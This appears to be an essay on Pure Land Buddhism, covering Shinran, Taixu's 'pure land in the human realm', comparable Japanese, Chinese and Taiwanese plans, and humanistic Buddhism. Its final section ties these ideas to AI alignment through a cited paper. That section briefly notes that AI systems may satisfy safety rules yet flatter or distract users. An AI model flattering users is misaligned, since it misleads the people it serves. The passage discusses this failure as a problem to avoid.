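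Later Buddhists eased the condition that people must aspire to awaken. Purelanders point out that Śākyamuni promises birth in the land for a single thought of Amitābha without mentioning this aspiration, and suggest that people willing to go there for the sake of awakening may already count as having it. They say that those not yet willing should at least be open to it. They also quote the Chinese monk Ouyi, who said that aspiring to the land out of deep faith is itself the aspiration to awaken. But they warn readers not to mistake the land for an eternal heaven of sensual indulgence.

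Shinran's solution is more radical. He holds that Amitābha gives people their entrusting, and that this entrusting is the wish to become a buddha and save others, so the dying man has the aspiration whether or not he knows it. He can therefore be born in the Pure Land, but Tanluan's warning can no longer be used to judge people by what they consciously want. A devotee might think mostly about the jewelled trees and still have received the right mind from Amitābha.

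Some people must have wanted the Pure Land for its pleasures, or Tanluan would not have written his warning. The complaint is probably fair to some devotees, then and now. By his standard, however, they misunderstand what they are asking for and cannot be born there until they want something other than pleasure.

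## Building a pure land by human means

Some Buddhist reformers of the early twentieth century thought that Pure Land devotees, in hoping for a better rebirth, were neglecting the world they lived in, and that Buddhists ought to build a pure land here. The Chinese monk Taixu (1890–1947) popularised the usual name for this, the "pure land in the human realm", in two essays for his journal *Haichaoyin* ("Sound of the Sea Tide") in 1926 and 1931. According to Zamorski (2025), in *‘This-Worldly’ Pure Lands and East Asian Modernity*, readers have usually taken the phrase to mean an ideal future human community that Buddhists can bring about in this impure world by their own actions.

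Zamorski considers the idea modern, although some Buddhists now cite canonical precedents for it. Daochuo, who ranked Sukhāvatī above Tuṣita, believed that people had been getting steadily worse at practice since the Buddha's death. If the world can only decline, it makes sense to leave it. The reformers believed in progress and thought that people could organise themselves to make their society better than any before it.

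The reformers also gave a new answer to the charge that seeking the Pure Land is selfish. The *Ten Doubts* had argued that beginners must train in Sukhāvatī before they can help anyone. The reformers replied that people who properly understand the Pure Land never want it only for themselves, and can start working for others now.

### What Taixu wanted to build

Taixu was interested in ideal societies before he wrote either essay. Reading Religion's *Anarchy in the Pure Land*, a review of Justin Ritzinger's book of that name, mentions two earlier essays from around the founding of the Chinese Republic in 1912. In them Taixu combined anarchist and socialist values with Buddhist ones, and hoped for a perfect society and a perfect self.

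In the 1926 essay he discussed the pure land alongside six kinds of utopia, from Indian mythology, Christian theology, Daoist and Confucian thought, ancient Western philosophy and modern literature. His own seems to be based on an idealised Buddhist community. Jones (2021) argues in *Taixu’s ‘On the Establishment of the Pure Land in the Human Realm’* that this essay is widely misunderstood. The essay contains many long quotations from the sutras, describes paradises as well as utopias, and makes only a tentative attempt to reconcile Buddhism with science. Jones says that "human realm" can mean anywhere in the Buddhist cosmos where humans live, which on the traditional map would include Uttarakuru.

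The 1931 essay, transcribed from a talk Taixu gave in November 1930, is more clearly about improving society on earth. Taixu calls the pure land a kind of good society and says that government, industry, education, the arts and morality must all contribute to it. He asks how hard it would be to turn an evil and impure China into a Chinese pure land if people had good and pure thoughts. He admits that the human world is far from perfect, but thinks people could create a pure land if they were willing to give up their preconceptions and make a reasonable effort.

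Taixu used Yogācāra philosophy, which Kuiji had used to defend Tuṣita, to explain how people could build a pure land. On this view, a person's consciousness contains good and bad "seeds", and good ones can ripen into better surroundings as well as a better character. Taixu also argued that everything in the universe is connected, so one person's good actions can affect the whole. Dharmākara's practice was likewise supposed to have produced Sukhāvatī, but he worked alone over uncountable aeons, while Taixu divided the work among millions of ordinary people.

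Taixu became more specific in a 1943 essay on the peace that should follow an Allied victory. He proposed a global university run jointly by all nations, with branches around the world, to train "great souls". A world congress would control a single international armed force, and no country would make weapons for its own use. Rich countries would help poor ones, and governments would plan production and consumption to prevent shortage and waste. These are mostly the proposals of a 1940s internationalist, but Taixu was more Buddhist in insisting that lasting peace depends on what people want, and that they must put the good of humanity before that of their nation, their family and themselves.

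Taixu did not think changing who owned things would be enough. He argued that property comes from grasping, so people cannot forget possessions while they are still attached to themselves. He predicted that they would grow lazy, try to get things without working for them, and let industry decline until everything was as it had been before. The *Larger Sutra* describes rich and poor as equally anxious about property, but Dharmākara vows to remove self-attachment as well as want. Taixu could not make such a vow on other people's behalf, so he had to rely on education and moral example.

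### Whether Taixu gave up Sukhāvatī

Taixu does not seem to have meant his pure land to replace the western one. In the 1930 talk he criticises Buddhists who hope only for a better rebirth and make no effort to improve the present world, but he also suggests that Sukhāvatī may well be on one of the planets astronomers can see. Jones finds that the 1926 essay does not discourage people from practising to be born there. Taixu objected to neglecting this world, so his criticism would not apply to a devotee who recited Amitābha's name and also ran a school.

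According to Xue Yu (2023), in *Maitreya Faith and Pure Land in the Human Realm*, Taixu promoted devotion to Maitreya and vowed to be reborn near him in Tuṣita. Maitreya's followers expect to return to earth with him, so this destination suited Taixu, whose main concern was the human world. The vow is also evidence that Taixu, though a modern thinker, was still interested in the afterlife.

Other Chinese Buddhists went on defending the western Pure Land in the traditional way. While Taixu was promoting his new "Buddhism for human life", the monk Yinguang was still discussing whether people should seek the western Pure Land or one in another direction. Jones, who introduces Yinguang's work in *Treatise Resolving Doubts About the Pure Land*, thinks it may be the last text to debate that question.

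### Other plans in China, Japan and Taiwan

Taixu was one of several Buddhists who published such plans within about a decade. Zamorski compares five of them. They did not cite one another's plans or form a movement, and they disagreed about politics and about how much Amitābha contributed to the result.

| Author | Where and when | What he proposed | Amitābha's part | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
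| Shiio Benkyō, Jōdo priest | Japan, 1918 | A "social Pure Land" | His land is real and expresses his compassion | The self should become one with household, country and society |
| Watanabe Kaigyoku, Jōdo priest | Japan, 1920 | "Spiritual reconstruction" of the world | Other-power remains essential | A community that gradually takes in all humanity |
| Tang Dayuan, layman | China, 1924 | A "New Pure Land" | He is a real saviour, whose vow helps the builders | A Buddhist answer to socialism |
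| Taixu, monk | China, 1926 and 1931 | A "pure land in the human realm" | He inspires the builders in the first essay; their own effort matters more in the second | Reform of China and then the world |
| Lin Qiuwu, monk | Taiwan, late 1920s | A "present-world Pure Land" | He is a literary figure | A classless society |

Priests of Jōdo, the Japanese school that goes back to Hōnen, were supposed to believe in a real western land and in other-power, and Watanabe and Shiio tried to remain orthodox. Watanabe treated business, manual labour and education as "auxiliary practices" that accompany reciting Amitābha's name. For centuries, Japanese Buddhists had been told to despise this defiled world and long for the Pure Land. Watanabe argued that these words should make people dissatisfied with society, so that they work unselfishly to change it.

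Tang insisted most strongly that he meant something real. He considered even the traditional recitation of Amitābha's name too abstract, because it dealt only with principles. In his New Pure Land, peasants, craftsmen, merchants and scholars would do their usual jobs while keeping Amitābha in mind, reflecting that they have no permanent self, and clearing their minds of passions and illusions. Tang admitted that his aims resembled those of the New Village movement, whose members tried to set up model communities in China, but he thought they had failed and his plan was more realistic. Apart from Amitābha's help, he gave no strong reason to expect his villagers to succeed.

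Lin interpreted the sutras' descriptions of the Pure Land most practically. He read the golden palaces, jewelled trees, and food and clothes that appear when needed as describing a happy and equal society that lacks nothing in housing, transport, hygiene or places of enjoyment. He wrote that this was no different from the society the Marxists expected. His article has two Xs in place of the word "communist", because Taiwan was a Japanese colony and the ideology was banned. Lin thought a Pure Land in the next life might appeal to elderly villagers, but that modern people should hear only about the one they could build. He approved of Huineng's criticism of people who look for the Pure Land in the west, while Shiio and Tang thought the mind-only reading of the Pure Land made it too private.

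None of the five treats the Pure Land as an individual's reward. In the sutras, Amitābha teaches a large audience who have no work and little to do with one another. Yang Wenhui, an earlier Chinese reformer, compared the Pure Land to a gigantic school. In the new plans, people have different occupations and need one another's help. This makes life less comfortable than in Sukhāvatī but gives residents more chances to practise generosity and patience, which Vimalakīrti thought people could not practise in a perfect world.

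### What came of the plans

Shiio's plan shows most clearly how such an ideal could go wrong. He wrote of negating oneself, abandoning one's "little ego" and becoming one with one's household, country and society. Zamorski connects this with his later involvement in Imperial Way Buddhism, which put the religion at the service of the Japanese imperial state. Early Buddhists also taught people to give up attachment to themselves, but they did not expect a monk to become attached to his country instead. Lin used similar Buddhist ideas to argue for the equality of classes in colonial Taiwan, so the doctrine alone did not determine a person's politics.

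Deng Zimei says in *The View on Cultivation of Venerable Master Hsing Yun's Humanistic Buddhism* that the communal practice Taixu promoted failed but inspired others. Deng contrasts this with the unprecedented success of Hsing Yun, the monk who led Fo Guang Shan, a large Buddhist organisation in Taiwan. This favourable judgement of Hsing Yun comes from a volume devoted to his work, and it concerns communal practice, which is a much smaller achievement than a transformed society.

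According to Jones, Taixu's successors in the movement known as humanistic Buddhism made the idea more coherent and modern. Hsing Yun used the Pure Land as the main model for his ideal society. Hsiao Ai-jung describes this society as adorned, prosperous, harmonious and compassionate, and as something to be brought about through daily Chan practice. In a passage that Chen Jianhuang (2019) quotes, Hsing Yun calls the human pure land a future society and says that everyone must keep the five precepts, which forbid killing, stealing, sexual misconduct, lying and intoxicants. If people also practised the bodhisattva's virtues and the eightfold path, he says, the ideal would not be hard to achieve.

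That is probably true, but the condition is very demanding. A country where nobody killed, stole or lied would already be close to a pure land, even without better buildings. Dharmākara designed his plan for people who have not met this condition, including murderers.

Hsing Yun remained devoted to Amitābha while pursuing this project. By his own account, he led more than a hundred seven-day retreats for reciting Amitābha's name. He held one every year for twenty-six years in the Taiwanese town of Yilan, and he founded recitation societies in more than ten places. His followers could therefore work for a better society and still hope to be born in Sukhāvatī.

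Sheng Yen, who founded another large Taiwanese organisation, Dharma Drum Mountain, had more modest expectations. In a short talk, he says that people often ask when he will finish building his pure land and his answer disappoints them. He says a person builds it in any moment of pure thought, speech and action, and he does not plan to find a site where everyone can build it together. An evil thought in the next moment, he says, produces a hell on earth. He adds that ordinary people cannot be completely pure, so they should notice their faults, feel ashamed and try again without hating themselves.

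Sheng Yen's example is a married couple, both his students, who quarrelled whenever they ate apples. The wife peeled hers for fear of pesticides, and the husband thought this wasted the best part. He suggested that they stop eating apples, and later told the husband to eat his wife's peel. Sheng Yen wanted them to stop forcing their habits on each other. This is much smaller in scale than a world congress, but people can do it immediately. It is also never finished, because the next quarrel undoes it. In this respect, Sheng Yen's pure land is the opposite of Sukhāvatī, where nobody falls back.

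### Better surroundings without awakening

Critics say these reformers turned a religious idea into a secular and political one without good reason. Zamorski reports this criticism but doesn't say whether it is right. If it is, the reformers kept the part of the Pure Land that most resembles a heaven and dropped what was supposed to distinguish it from one.

The charge is strongest against Lin. Without Amitābha or a future life, his Pure Land is mainly a fair and comfortable society. The people of Uttarakuru have plenty too, and they do not practise. Lin expected bodhisattvas to lead the way to his Pure Land and wanted them to relieve the suffering of all living beings. But relieving poverty is different from ending rebirth, and he does not explain how people with good housing and transport would awaken. The charge is much weaker against Tang and Watanabe, who wanted people to keep Amitābha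 in mind while they worked.

Better surroundings can also help people awaken. Most of the difficulties that the *Ten Doubts* finds in this world come from other people, so honest government and good schools might ease some of them. The residents of a human pure land would still fall ill, grow old and lose friends, which would give them the shock that gods of the form sphere lack.

A human pure land would be unreliable, however. Even Abhirati declines after its buddha dies, and human reformers die much sooner, leaving successors who may not continue their work. No institution can guarantee that its members will avoid rebirth in a miserable realm. A society that is still being built does not help people who die before it is finished, unless they can be reborn into it.

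Sheng Yen has the best answer to this. In a 1999 article, he argues that when people's minds are pure, their actions become pure and influence the society around them. He describes helping oneself and others in this world as preparation for birth in a buddha's land. On this view, people begin training in the human pure land and continue in Sukhāvatī. Reformers lose the aim of awakening only if they expect the human pure land to replace Sukhāvatī. But Sheng Yen's answer works only for people who believe in rebirth, so it does not help Lin's modern reader.

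### Comfort, growth and artificial intelligence

Lin thought science could show that his Pure Land was possible. People who design artificial intelligence (AI) today have to decide, as he did, what a comfortable and helpful environment should do for the people in it.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) discuss this in relation to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions and goals. They work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and various universities. They argue that researchers have concentrated on preventing harm, and that a system can satisfy a long list of safety rules and still flatter or distract its users. They compare this focus with that of twentieth-century psychologists, who learned a great deal about mental illness but could not work out from that alone what a good life is. They want AI systems to stay safe and actively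 support human flourishing.

The heavens have a similar fault, since they keep the gods comfortable without making them wiser. An AI system that only gave people what they asked for would have the same fault as the gods' wishing lake. Laukkonen and colleagues would include meaning, character and close relationships in flourishing, as well as health and satisfaction with life. A Buddhist would also ask whether people craved less after using the system for a few years.

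Laukkonen and colleagues warn that, under their own proposal, designers who try to improve people may impose a narrow idea of the good life on them and call it kindness. They therefore distinguish guidance that people have agreed to from guidance that others impose. A person may ask a system to help them act on their deeper goals, but they should still choose those goals themselves. The researchers also want many independent bodies to oversee such systems, so that no single institution decides what is good for everyone.

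Sukhāvatī passes part of this test. Its residents wished to be born there, and they may leave to help others. But Dharmākara alone decided what the land was for, and he removes the residents' self-attachment without asking how much of it they want to keep. His devotees accept this because they believe Amitābha is fully awakened and acts out of compassion. No human or machine builder can assume either about itself. Shiio presumably thought his social Pure Land would be good for people too. A human project therefore needs ways for the people inside it to object and change the plan. Dharmākara provided none, and his devotees do not think he needed to.
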